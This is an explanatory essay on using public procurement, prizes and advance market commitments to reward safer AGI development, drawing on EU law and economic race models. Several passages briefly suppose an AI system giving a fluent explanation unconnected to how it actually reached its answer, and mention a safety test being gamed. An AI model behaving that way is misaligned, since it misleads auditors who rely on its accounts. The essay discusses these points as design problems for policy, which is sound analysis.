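# Using public procurement of innovation to reward safe AGI development

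## How governments buy technology that does not yet exist

Public procurement of innovation is government purchasing meant to bring about a product or service that the market does not yet offer. Governments have done this for a long time, and the European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007) lists the Internet Protocol and the Global Positioning System among the results of publicly purchased research. One proposal would apply the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Companies racing to build AGI have a reason to skimp on safety, because careful work is slow and the winner may take most of the profit. As a very large customer, a government could pay them to develop AGI safely.

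In *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the economists Naudé and Dimitri make the same case for the narrower AI already in use that they had earlier made for AGI. They begin by complaining that there are hundreds of ethics guidelines for AI and developers have no strong incentive to follow any of them. Public buyers could provide that incentive through what they spend.

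If a regional hospital authority wants software to read chest scans and several firms sell it, the authority writes down its requirements, compares the bids and signs a contract. If it wants a diagnostic system whose reasoning an outside auditor can check, and nobody sells one, it has no bids to compare. It has to describe a problem instead of a product, and somebody has to pay for work that may fail. In *EU Innovation Act*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Wolf writes that this kind of buying has a fundamentally different risk profile from ordinary purchasing, and doubts that many municipal bodies could manage it without outside help.

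Governments have mostly taken the safer approach to supporting innovation, becoming early customers for things somebody had already invented. Naudé and Dimitri want them to pay earlier, before the design is settled.

### Paying for effort or paying for success

Push funding pays for research whatever its result. Pull funding pays only for success. Suppose the auditable system would cost €10 million to develop and has one chance in four of working. With push funding the authority pays the €10 million, and three times out of four it gets nothing it can use. With pull funding it promises a reward and leaves the firm to finance the work. A firm that cares only about its average return will try if

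*p* × *V* ≥ *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the profit from succeeding and *C* the cost of development. Here *V* has to be at least €40 million. The authority's average bill comes to the same €10 million either way (a quarter of €40 million), so pull funding is not cheaper in this simple case. It does move the risk of failure onto the firm, along with the job of estimating the odds. A firm that privately thinks its own design hopeless may still accept a research contract, but it has no reason to spend its own money chasing the reward.

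Pull funding has two weaknesses. Small firms may not be able to raise €10 million in advance, and the buyer must define success beforehand, which is much easier for a vaccine than for a safe AI system.

### Pre-commercial procurement, step by step

Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) is the EU method of buying research and development from several competing firms in phases, separately from any later purchase of the product. The Commission set it out in a 2007 Communication, a policy document that explains how to work within existing law and creates no new law. For the hospital authority, it would work roughly as follows.

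1. The authority consults the market. It publishes the problem and asks firms and researchers what seems feasible. The Communication itself has no such step, but a buyer that skips it can hardly know whether new research is necessary at all.
2. Several firms win contracts to explore and design a solution. The Commission's illustration starts with five.
3. The authority evaluates the designs and pays the firms with the best ones (three, in the illustration) to build prototypes.
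4. After another evaluation, at least two firms go on to develop a small series of first products, which the authority tries out in working hospitals.
5. If the tests go well, the authority opens a separate tender for commercial supply. Any of the original five may bid, and so may a firm that took no part in the research.

This is push funding with some pull. The authority pays for each phase whether or not the work succeeds, but only firms that do good work get the next contract. The Commission's reason for keeping two firms to the end is to preserve a competitive market and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The middle phases are the main attraction for anyone interested in safety, because the buyer can test prototypes in real conditions while firms can still change the design and industry standards are still unsettled.

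The other distinctive feature of pre-commercial procurement is that the buyer and the firms share the risk. The firms normally keep the intellectual property and in return charge less than they would for exclusive development, so the buyer can afford several competing projects at once. Keeping the rights also gives the firms more reason to develop the product further. The buyer can still ask for a free licence for its own use, and can require the firms to license the technology to others on fair terms.

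Because the buyer shares the benefits in PCP, it falls outside the EU's procurement directives, which cover research services only where the buyer keeps all the benefits and pays the whole cost, as the European Commission's *European Innovation Act* (2026) explains. The Commission blames the resulting lack of common rules for Europe's slow uptake. By its figures, the EU spends 0.6% of its procurement budget on research and development, about €17 billion a year, against 3.5% in the United States and 5% in South Korea. Most of the American money has been military, and defence and space agencies did nine-tenths of federal research buying in 2004.

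PCP does not include a sale. A firm can develop the best auditable diagnostic system, pass every test and still lose the final tender. The research contract may still be worthwhile for a start-up. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) presumably needs research money less, and might want a customer for the finished system.

### The innovation partnership and the reform of 2026

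The innovation partnership, an EU procedure introduced in 2014, combines the development and purchase of a new product in one contract. Under Article 31 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a hospital authority, for example, would hold a single competition at the start and choose one or more partners. It would pay them in instalments as they reached intermediate targets. It could then buy the finished system from them without another tender, provided that the system met the agreed performance level and stayed within the agreed maximum cost. If it had reserved the right, the authority could also drop a partner or end the partnership after any phase.

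The firm gets a much better reason to invest, but the authority has to choose its possible suppliers before anyone knows which approach works, so a latecomer with a better system cannot compete for that contract. Licata (2025), in *Transformative Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless thinks the procedure is underused and well suited to AI, because buyer and firm can develop and validate a system together before the buyer commits to it.

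Both methods may soon change. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a European Innovation Act and a Public Procurement Act, which would replace the existing directives. A new "innovation procedure" would replace the innovation partnership, as Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) reported from a July draft. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, the buyer would put forward a societal challenge, consult the market, select participants, test and validate what they produce, and then buy directly from whoever succeeded. The new procedure would thus keep the partnership's central idea of combining research and purchase. Firms would generally keep their intellectual property here too.

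PCP would move to the Innovation Act, which would give it its first EU-wide legal procedure and keep its main features from 2007. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* also describes a European preference that matters more for AGI than for hospital software. By default, buyers would open research contracts only to bidders from the EU and from countries whose trade agreements cover such research, currently the European Economic Area and the Western Balkans. At least half of the research would have to take place there. Buyers could admit firms from other countries that have a procurement agreement with the EU if too few suitable bidders came forward or the costs were disproportionate. An American frontier developer would probably have to rely on that exception or bid through a European subsidiary.

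None of this is law yet. According to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026), adoption is unlikely before late 2027, and the Procurement Act would apply only two years after entering into force. The innovation partnership would therefore remain available until about the end of 2029. In 2007 the Commission worried that public spending often works on a shorter time scale than technological innovation. AI raises the opposite worry, that the technology will develop faster than governments can buy it.

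### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product if it meets a stated specification. It is the purest pull instrument discussed here. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* (Pinsent, 2024) gives as examples a $1.5 billion pledge that governments and philanthropists made in 2007 for pneumococcal vaccines, and Frontier, a $925 million fund for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The sponsors did not have to pick the winning technology in either case.

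A health ministry that wants to use an AMC to get the auditable diagnostic system needs a specification that outsiders can test. It might require that an auditor who has read the system's record of a case can predict how the diagnosis will change when somebody alters the scan. Requiring only that the system "explains its reasoning" would be too weak, because a system can produce a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The specification would also need a minimum accuracy, or a firm could pass with a simple program that is transparent but diagnoses poorly.

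The ministry then sets a price and quantity. If each reading costs €10 to deliver and the ministry promises €50 apiece for the first million, a successful firm earns €40 million above its running costs, which matches the threshold calculated earlier. If two firms expect to qualify and split the million readings, neither can count on that sum, and the ministry may have to promise more. A subsidy is a weaker promise than a purchase guarantee because it pays out only when hospitals order the product.

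An independent body, not the ministry, has to decide whether a product qualifies. Once a firm has spent its €10 million, the ministry could save money by finding fault with the product, and a firm that foresees this will stay away. The sponsors also have to bind themselves legally to pay, so that a later government cannot spend the money on something else. Vaccines already had regulators and trial methods, but for AI safety somebody would first have to establish a test that both sides trusted, and keep it difficult to game for as long as the offer stood.

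### Three ways to reward safety

The simplest way to use procurement for safety is to attach safety conditions to AI that the government is buying anyway. For example, the hospital authority could refuse to buy scan-reading software that it cannot audit. Such a condition is easy to announce and applies to the whole purchasing budget, not just the small part spent on research. It works best when at least one firm can already meet it. Otherwise the authority gets either no bids or bids from firms that only promise to meet the condition.

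Enforcing the condition is harder. Licata points out that the quality of an AI system often becomes apparent only during the contract, long after the buyer has scored the bids. Suppliers usually know far more than their customers, and the model contract clauses available to European buyers often rely on standards and documentation that suppliers provide. A hospital authority could end up with software that meets only the vendor's definition of auditable. It may also have to trade off accuracy against transparency, since more accurate algorithms tend to be less transparent.

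Governments can instead buy research into safer designs, through PCP or an innovation partnership. This lets them influence a system while engineers are still deciding how it will work, and it makes sense when no product meets the condition yet. Under PCP the firm can use what it learns in its other products, so a method for auditing diagnoses might spread well beyond hospitals, but so might advances in capability. Money for a safer diagnostic system also pays for engineers, data and computing power that can make the firm's models more capable, and a contract cannot easily separate those gains from the safety work.

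The remaining option is to guarantee a market for safety tools, through an advance market commitment or something similar. The product would be an auditing tool rather than the diagnostic system, so the seller would not need to be in the AGI race. A small firm could build software that checks other companies' systems, knowing it would have a buyer. This avoids paying the companies in the race directly, but frontier developers would have no duty to use the tool. The guarantee would probably also need a safety condition, under which hospitals would refuse systems that had not passed the check.

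### What the law lets a buyer demand

In the EU, Article 67 of the 2014 directive requires the criteria for awarding a contract to be linked to the contract's subject matter. The link can be fairly loose and can cover how a supplier makes the product as well as what the product does, so the hospital authority could give points for how a firm trained and tested the diagnostic system. But the directive's preamble rules out criteria about a firm's general corporate policy, so the authority could not give points for a bidder's promise to slow down its AGI research, or for a good safety plan for a model that the hospital would never use. This seriously limits the proposal, because the dangerous shortcuts in a race may well be in systems that no public body is buying. The reform would keep the rule, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*.

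Pre-commercial procurement (PCP) falls outside the EU's public procurement directive, so Article 67 does not apply to it, but state aid rules do. The European Commission treats a price above the market rate for research services as state aid, which it normally has to assess. A European government could therefore pay well for safety research but could not simply overpay a developer in the hope of more careful behaviour.

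American law puts a different limit on the president. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets presidents set purchasing policy for the whole federal government, but only to make procurement economical and efficient. In 1979 a federal appeals court let President Carter tie large contracts to wage and price guidelines because it saw a close enough connection to lower government costs. But in 2022 and 2023 several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19, finding that the Act probably did not authorize it. A president could reasonably argue that requiring federal agencies to buy only AI they can audit would save money, since unreliable software is expensive. An order that every contractor follow safety rules in all its AGI research would be more like the vaccine mandate, and Congress would probably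 have to legislate for it.

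## Economic models of procurement in an AGI race

Whether public money would make AGI developers more careful depends on why they cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the standard mathematical explanation.

### Why racing teams cut corners

In one model of an AGI race, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and success is worth 1 to the winner. If the winner succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *E*, where *E* is its enmity towards its rivals, so at *E* = 1 a rival's success is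 as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *sE* to it. But with *n* teams it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

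*s* = *μ* / (*nE*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. A large *μ* means that skill counts for much more than haste, so teams have less reason to skimp.

Knowledge of capabilities can make things worse. With *μ* = 2 and *E* = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
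|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A leader who can see a rival close behind has to give up safety to stay ahead. Extra teams increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. They then reduce it slightly, because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

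The result about knowledge of rivals seems fragile. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is high enough, the firms restrain themselves without government intervention, though hiding their capabilities makes restraint harder. The later models look more realistic on this point, because real developers respond to each other over time and a tiny lead does not guarantee victory. This is mildly encouraging for procurement, since a public contract can require disclosure.

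Young (2025) complains in *Who's Driving?* that Armstrong and colleagues describe the race without proposing a mechanism to stabilise cooperation. Naudé and Dimitri had noticed a similar gap some years earlier. If fewer teams and less reward for haste would help, what could a government do to bring about either?

### The all-pay contest

Their answer, *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, treats the race as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant bears its costs and only the winner takes the prize. A team that invests *x* against a rival's *y* wins with probability

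*a* · *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

Here *a* is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and *b* measures how hard the research is. If *b* is above zero, even a team with no rival has a chance of success below *a*. Each unit of investment costs *c*, and winning is worth 1. Teams want the best chance of winning they can get without expecting to lose money.

That proviso does most of the work. Expected profit is the chance of winning minus *cx*, and it stays at or above zero only while

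*x* + *y* ≤ *a*/*c* − *b*

The right-hand side is the team's competition coefficient, the largest total investment in the race at which it can still break even. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the coefficient is 4, so a team on its own invests 4 and has a 40% chance of reaching AGI. It spends 0.4 and expects to win 0.4.

A rival with the same technology but a unit cost of 0.125 would have a coefficient of 3. It could break even only while total investment is 3 or less, but the first team will keep investing up to 4, so the rival stays out. Only the strongest team invests, unless several tie for first place. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that an AGI race is unlikely ever to have many serious entrants, which would be reassuring if races with many entrants are the dangerous ones.

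The conclusion depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises profit, as economists usually assume firms do, it invests only about 1.2 when alone, so the weaker team can compete. In equilibrium, the stronger team invests 0.8 and the weaker team 2.2, which makes the weaker team more likely to win. The two economists also prove this case, but their policy advice relies mostly on the first one.

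The contest also has no equivalent of Armstrong and colleagues' crowding effect. Five identical teams with a coefficient of 4 invest 4 in total, the same as one team would, and the overall chance of AGI is still 40%. Real people who fall behind may not simply give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Unsafe choices were common even where the private risk was highest.

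### Adding a second prize or a tax

An intermediate prize rewards an advanced AI result short of the winning AGI. Suppose the prize is worth *α*, and the chance of winning only this prize depends on *d* in the same way that the chance of reaching AGI depends on *a*. Then *a* becomes *a* + *αd* in the competition coefficient. A tax at rate *t* on the winning AGI changes *a* to (1 − *t*)*a*. Both policies change what a team expects to earn, and therefore how much it invests, but they don't change the technology. The formula for the chance of reaching AGI therefore still uses the original *a*.

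| Policy | Investment | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 | 40% |
| Intermediate prize (*α* = 0.4, *d* = 0.5) | 0.7/0.1 − 1 = 6 | about 43% |
| Tax of 50% | 0.25/0.1 − 1 = 1.5 | 30% |

The prize raises investment by half but the chance of AGI by only three percentage points, because the team's chance is already fairly close to its technical limit of 50%. A tax of 40% would exactly cancel the prize, and without the prize a tax of 80% would stop all investment. A prize can also start a race that would not otherwise happen. If the unit cost were 0.6, the prize would lead one team to invest when otherwise none would.

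### The authors' case for procurement

Naudé and Dimitri see public procurement as the practical way to offer an intermediate prize. They also expect it to have several effects that are not in their equations.

A buyer could require developers to build constraints into the system. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes internal constraints, such as giving an AGI limited autonomy or no goals of its own, from external ones, such as first running it in a virtual world with no direct contact with the real one. He doubted that anyone could keep such a world sealed. The buyer could also pay for complementary inventions, especially technologies that enhance human intelligence or combine it with artificial intelligence. Some of the proposed examples, such as research on uploading brains to computers, are very different from anything a procurement office has bought.

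Their more practical argument is about coordination. A large buyer could limit wasteful competition by using pre-commercial procurement and the innovation partnership, which bring buyers and developers together. In a shorter, popular account, *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, Naudé and Dimitri add that public buyers could help with the high sunk costs of research on friendly AGI and spread knowledge of the technology.

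Finally, they describe AGI as a "single-best effort" public good, meaning that one country or coalition can supply it and everyone benefits once it exists. They therefore argue that a coalition of governments such as the EU, rather than technology companies, should lead the work. They acknowledge that this comes close to nationalising AGI, and count it as an advantage that private monopolies would not capture all the profits. But a public good by definition benefits everyone, so the argument depends on the AGI turning out to be safe.

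### Would the prize make the race safer?

Naudé and Dimitri's model of the contest has no safety variable. Teams choose only how much to invest, and the possible outcomes are AGI, a lesser AI and nothing. In the model, a government prize without conditions can therefore only make the race faster. Naudé and Dimitri hope that the extra money would go into quality, but this does not follow from their model. They also write that procurement would reduce the pay-off to contestants, whereas an intermediate prize raises it. They acknowledge that the prize makes AGI more likely and public control "even more urgent".

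Their solution is to buy friendly AGI and tax unfriendly AGI, with a rate that rises to 100% for the most dangerous kind. A small extension of the example shows that either policy could favor the safer developer, but only the tax slows the race. Suppose that the weaker team has higher costs because it is careful. Without any policy, the careless team invests 4 and the careful one stays out. A prize open to both leaves the careless team ahead, by 6 to 4.6. A 30% tax on unsafe AGI, however, cuts the careless team's coefficient to 2.5. The careful team is then the only one to invest. It invests 3 and reaches AGI with a probability of 37.5%. A prize reserved for the careful team also puts it ahead, by 4.6 to 4, but AGI then becomes slightly more likely than it was with no policy (41%).

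This is roughly the best case for the proposal, and it assumes the government can tell the two teams apart. The tax also falls due after someone has built an unfriendly AGI, when there may be nobody left to collect it or the winner may be too powerful to be forced to pay. A purchase condition can at least apply earlier, to prototypes.

Naudé and Dimitri also model a single government. They accepted that taxing AGI would eventually need global coordination, but thought this less pressing while a handful of countries did most of the research. A footnote in an early draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) is one of the few direct replies. It objects that taxes and procurement assume that the whole race takes place within one state. If the leading developers are in two rival states, a tax in one gives the lead to the other.

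Newer models include the danger explicitly, and they suggest that how a government divides its money matters a great deal. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on speeding up research. Gan's illustrative scenario starts from AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through it in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

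*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1) · *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*)

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage of arriving early, *Π* the winner's prize and *B* what every lab keeps if there is no catastrophe. In Gan's scenario this comes to 8.3% a month, and most of it is due to the contest for the prize. Under a common rule the figure is 0.25%.

Gan does not discuss procurement, but the formula applies to it easily. Suppose a government adds a sum worth a third of the prize, payable only if there is no catastrophe. If the winner gets all of it, *Π* rises, the threshold rises to about 9.3%, and the labs race harder. If the government splits the same sum equally among all three labs, whoever finishes first, *B* rises instead and the threshold falls to about 7.2%. A buyer that wants to reduce racing should therefore promise contracts to every developer that meets its standard,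 rather than one large contract to the winner. The effect is still small compared with that of a common rule, and it requires a payment comparable to the commercial value of winning.

Safety conditions and purchases of safety tools also lose some of their effect when labs respond by speeding up. Gan models a requirement that every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk to 63% if no lab changed speed, but the labs speed up and the risk falls only to 66%. Most of the gain remains, so on these numbers buying complementary inventions is still worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, though it never rules out racing.

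*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra support may improve safety because firms can invest in both speed and safety, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and supporting them afterwards.

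The same model offers some support for a public AGI project, because a government competitor that put safety first could encourage private developers to be more cautious. Such a project is milder than nationalisation, and it avoids having to write a contract that a private developer cannot game. The government would still have to build something good enough for private firms to take seriously.

### The premises of 2019

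Naudé and Dimitri called AGI a "still far-off dream", which left plenty of time to design a procurement system. As of late 2026, there may no longer be that much time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back international work on the tools for slowing down.

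The other premise was that there were about half a dozen serious teams. That number has held up better than the choice of companies. Their evidence was that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, and they noted that this left out Chinese firms. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. According to Gan, they were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Only Google is on both lists. A government that had chosen its long-term AGI partners from the patent figures would have missed most of the companies it now needs to influence.

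### A contract that pays for ethics

The 2021 paper adds the variable that the contest lacks. Naudé and Dimitri restrict the paper to narrow AI, so it is not strictly a model of the AGI race, but it is their most explicit account of how a purchase could reward good behaviour. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) make the same argument with a simple procurement model in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book.

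A firm spends *C* on ordinary development and *ce* on reaching an ethical level *e*, where *c* is now the cost of each unit of ethics. The public buyer funds it with probability *θ*(*e*), which is zero when *e* is zero and rises with *e*. A funded firm receives *p* if the project succeeds and *q* if it fails, and keeps its market revenue *R* from a success. An unfunded firm gets nothing. If *π* is the probability of technical success, the firm's best total effort satisfies

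*π*′(*C* + *ce*) = 1 / (*R* + *p* − *q*)

If a firm receives *p* for success and *q* for failure, *q* is push funding and the difference *p* − *q* is pull funding. Once the firm has funding, only the difference affects its effort. The firm keeps spending until the last euro adds only one euro to its expected reward.

Suppose *π*(*C* + *ce*) = 0.5 × (1 − exp(−0.1 × (*C* + *ce*))), where *e* is the ethical level, exp is the exponential function, and spending is in millions of euros. The first €1 million of spending raises the chance of success by at most five percentage points. If a small company with a socially useful product would earn €15 million in revenue from success, it can expect to earn back at most €0.75 million of that first million. Without a contract, it therefore invests nothing. If the buyer sets *p* − *q* = €25 million, success is worth €40 million more than failure, so the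 company invests €6.9 million and has a 25% chance of success.

A firm with revenue of 1,000 would invest 39.1 without a contract, and the same payment would raise this to 39.4, a change of under 1%. The buyer would have to offer about 480 to raise the firm's investment by a tenth. Frontier developers presumably resemble this firm much more than the small one.

The contract looks better than it is partly because Naudé and Dimitri assume that the buyer can observe *e*. They recommend verifying it through outside audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), rewards for finding flaws and shared reports of accidents. They also warn that a system that keeps learning can drift from its ethical standard after delivery. But their equations include neither verification nor drift. If the buyer sees only what the firm reports, the contract rewards the firm for good reports rather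 than for *e* itself.

The second assumption, which is stranger, is that ethics spending and ordinary spending enter *π* as a simple sum, so a euro spent on ethics helps the project succeed technically just as much as a euro spent on engineers or computing power. If the firm can choose *e* freely, it will move its whole budget into ethics, because doing so improves its chance of funding and loses it nothing, and *C* will fall to zero. Race models assume instead that safety reduces a developer's speed or performance. The contract model leaves out this trade-off, which is the reason an incentive is needed.

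Ordinary markets already reward some kinds of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, which suffer when the model gives bad advice or offends their customers. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit. Minimum safety levels raise investment, although strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. A public buyer that paid more for reliability could plausibly raise investment too. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and businesses have much less reason to pay for protection against those, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

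Setting an unfunded firm's payoff to zero also leaves out the choice that matters most for AGI, which is to refuse the contract. The firm with revenue of 1,000 expects a profit of about 451 on its own. If the buyer offers 25 for success and nothing for failure, the firm's expected profit rises to about 463, even if funding is certain. It would therefore accept at most about 12 in safety costs that did not raise its chance of technical success. If the buyer asked for anything more expensive, or for a delay that might lose the firm first place, the firm would do better to refuse.

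## What studies of past government purchasing found

Naudé and Dimitri's contract model implies that a public contract should influence a small firm much more than a large one. Studies of real purchasing are mostly consistent with this. None of them is about AGI, but several test a step that the proposal relies on.

### Does purchasing change what firms invent?

In 2009 Germany changed its law so that public buyers could make innovation a criterion for choosing a supplier. A town that would once have ordered 280 street lights with 70-watt sodium lamps could now ask bidders to light 18 streets to a certain brightness with 85% less energy, and let them choose the technology. Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2018), in *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation*, studied the effect using a survey of 3,410 German firms. About 3% had won a contract that involved innovation. The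 share of turnover from new products was 8.7 percentage points higher at these firms than at similar firms, a large difference given that the average share was also 8.7%. Ordinary public contracts made no detectable difference.

Czarnitzki and colleagues scaled this up to €13 billion of new-product sales in 2012, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Firms that win such contracts may be unusually innovative to begin with, but comparing firms with their own past gives almost the same total. The economists did not know how much public buyers spent on the contracts, so part of the €13 billion may be the government's own purchases.

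The bigger problem for AGI is that the gain came mainly from products that were new to the firm but not to the market. For products new to the market, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Research grants were associated with more of both kinds. Czarnitzki and colleagues had expected this pattern for procurement, because officials can damage their careers by buying something that fails, while others benefit if it works. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) even finds that German firms more exposed to procurement are slightly less likely to introduce products new to the market.

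Green procurement is a closer parallel to safety. Krieger, of the German research institute ZEW, and a co-author found that it made firms about 20 percentage points more likely to introduce greener products. Small and medium-sized firms drove this result. The effect on larger firms was not significant, and neither was the effect on how environmentally friendly firms' processes were. Both limits matter for AGI because frontier developers are large, and many of the shortcuts in a race would be in how they train and test their systems.

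The wording of a request can matter a great deal, at least for small firms. From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of research competition at the same time. Conventional competitions asked for a very specific technology, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while open ones let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 applicants that had never won an award from the programme. Three officials scored each application independently and the budget determined the cut-off, so firms just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar.

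An open award of about $50,000 raised a firm's chance of winning a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of receiving venture capital investment by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards were three times as large but had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. However, they made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which Howell and colleagues regard as a kind of lock-in. Open competitions attracted younger firms, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions also benefited from open awards.

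This suggests that a government should ask for, say, a way to detect deception in an AI model rather than a particular technique. A completely open call would be risky, though. The open awards worked partly because firms could adapt something they were already developing for private customers. An AI developer with the same freedom might well propose a capability it already planned to sell and describe it as safety research.

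The most direct evidence on AI comes from China. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and 28,023 public security contracts involving them. These contracts can give a firm access to surveillance video for training its software. The economists compared firms whose first such contract came from an area with many high-resolution cameras per person to firms that started in an area with few. Over three years, firms in the first group released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20% on their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government use.

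Both groups had won contracts, so the comparison measures the value of the data, not of public purchasing itself. It also counts products without measuring their quality, although the result holds when only major releases are counted. A government may have the most influence over AI developers when it can offer something they cannot buy elsewhere. For AGI safety, that could be classified knowledge about weapons, which a developer needs to test whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

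In the Chinese case, the police wanted surveillance software, and firms made more of it. In a 2021 version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues warned that such demand may promote growth but distort innovation and infringe civil liberties. Governments could use procurement to steer developers toward military AI just as effectively as toward safe AI.

### Do a buyer's standards spread to private markets?

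If governments buy too little AI to change developers' behaviour directly, they might still set a standard that private customers copy. Something like this happened in California in the 2000s, when a number of cities began to require green certification for their own new buildings, usually under a private rating scheme called LEED, but did not require it of private developers. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, compared 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size where the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car, was about as popular. Private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings a year for certification in the cities with a policy, an increase of 30%. In neighbouring cities with no policy of their own, the increase was 12%.

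The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because when Simcoe and Toffel followed cities over time, the change in cities with a policy was no longer statistically significant, although the change in neighbouring cities was. The most plausible explanation for the spread is that developers had been waiting for architects to learn the standard, while architects had been waiting for clients who wanted it. The public rule gave both a reason to start. Requiring every AI system sold to government to pass an outside audit could similarly create a supply of auditors, whom private customers could then hire.

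Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their result where government is a small customer, the investment brings few direct benefits or the standard is already mature. AI safety standards are not mature, but the other two conditions probably count against using procurement to reward safe AI development. American governments paid for about a quarter of building maintenance and repair, presumably far more than their share of spending on frontier AI. LEED-certified buildings earned 3–5% more rent, whereas protection against catastrophe brings an AI customer little direct benefit.

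A standard can also spread without achieving its purpose. LEED gives points more for design features than for measured energy use, and some observers doubt that every certified building saves energy. Simcoe and Toffel add that a sharp pass mark may tempt suppliers to do just enough to pass when they would otherwise have done more.

### Did the vaccine commitment work?

The best-known test of an advance market commitment (AMC) is the $1.5 billion that five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the terms, describe them in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Firms competed for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. A firm that promised to supply a given share of the 200 million doses needed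 each year could claim the same share of the fund, paid as a subsidy on its early sales. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

Linking the money to capacity was important because, with a flat subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

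By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and by 2018 nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting them, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the AMC, so Pinsent goes too far in crediting it with saving these lives and with speeding up both development and distribution by about five years.

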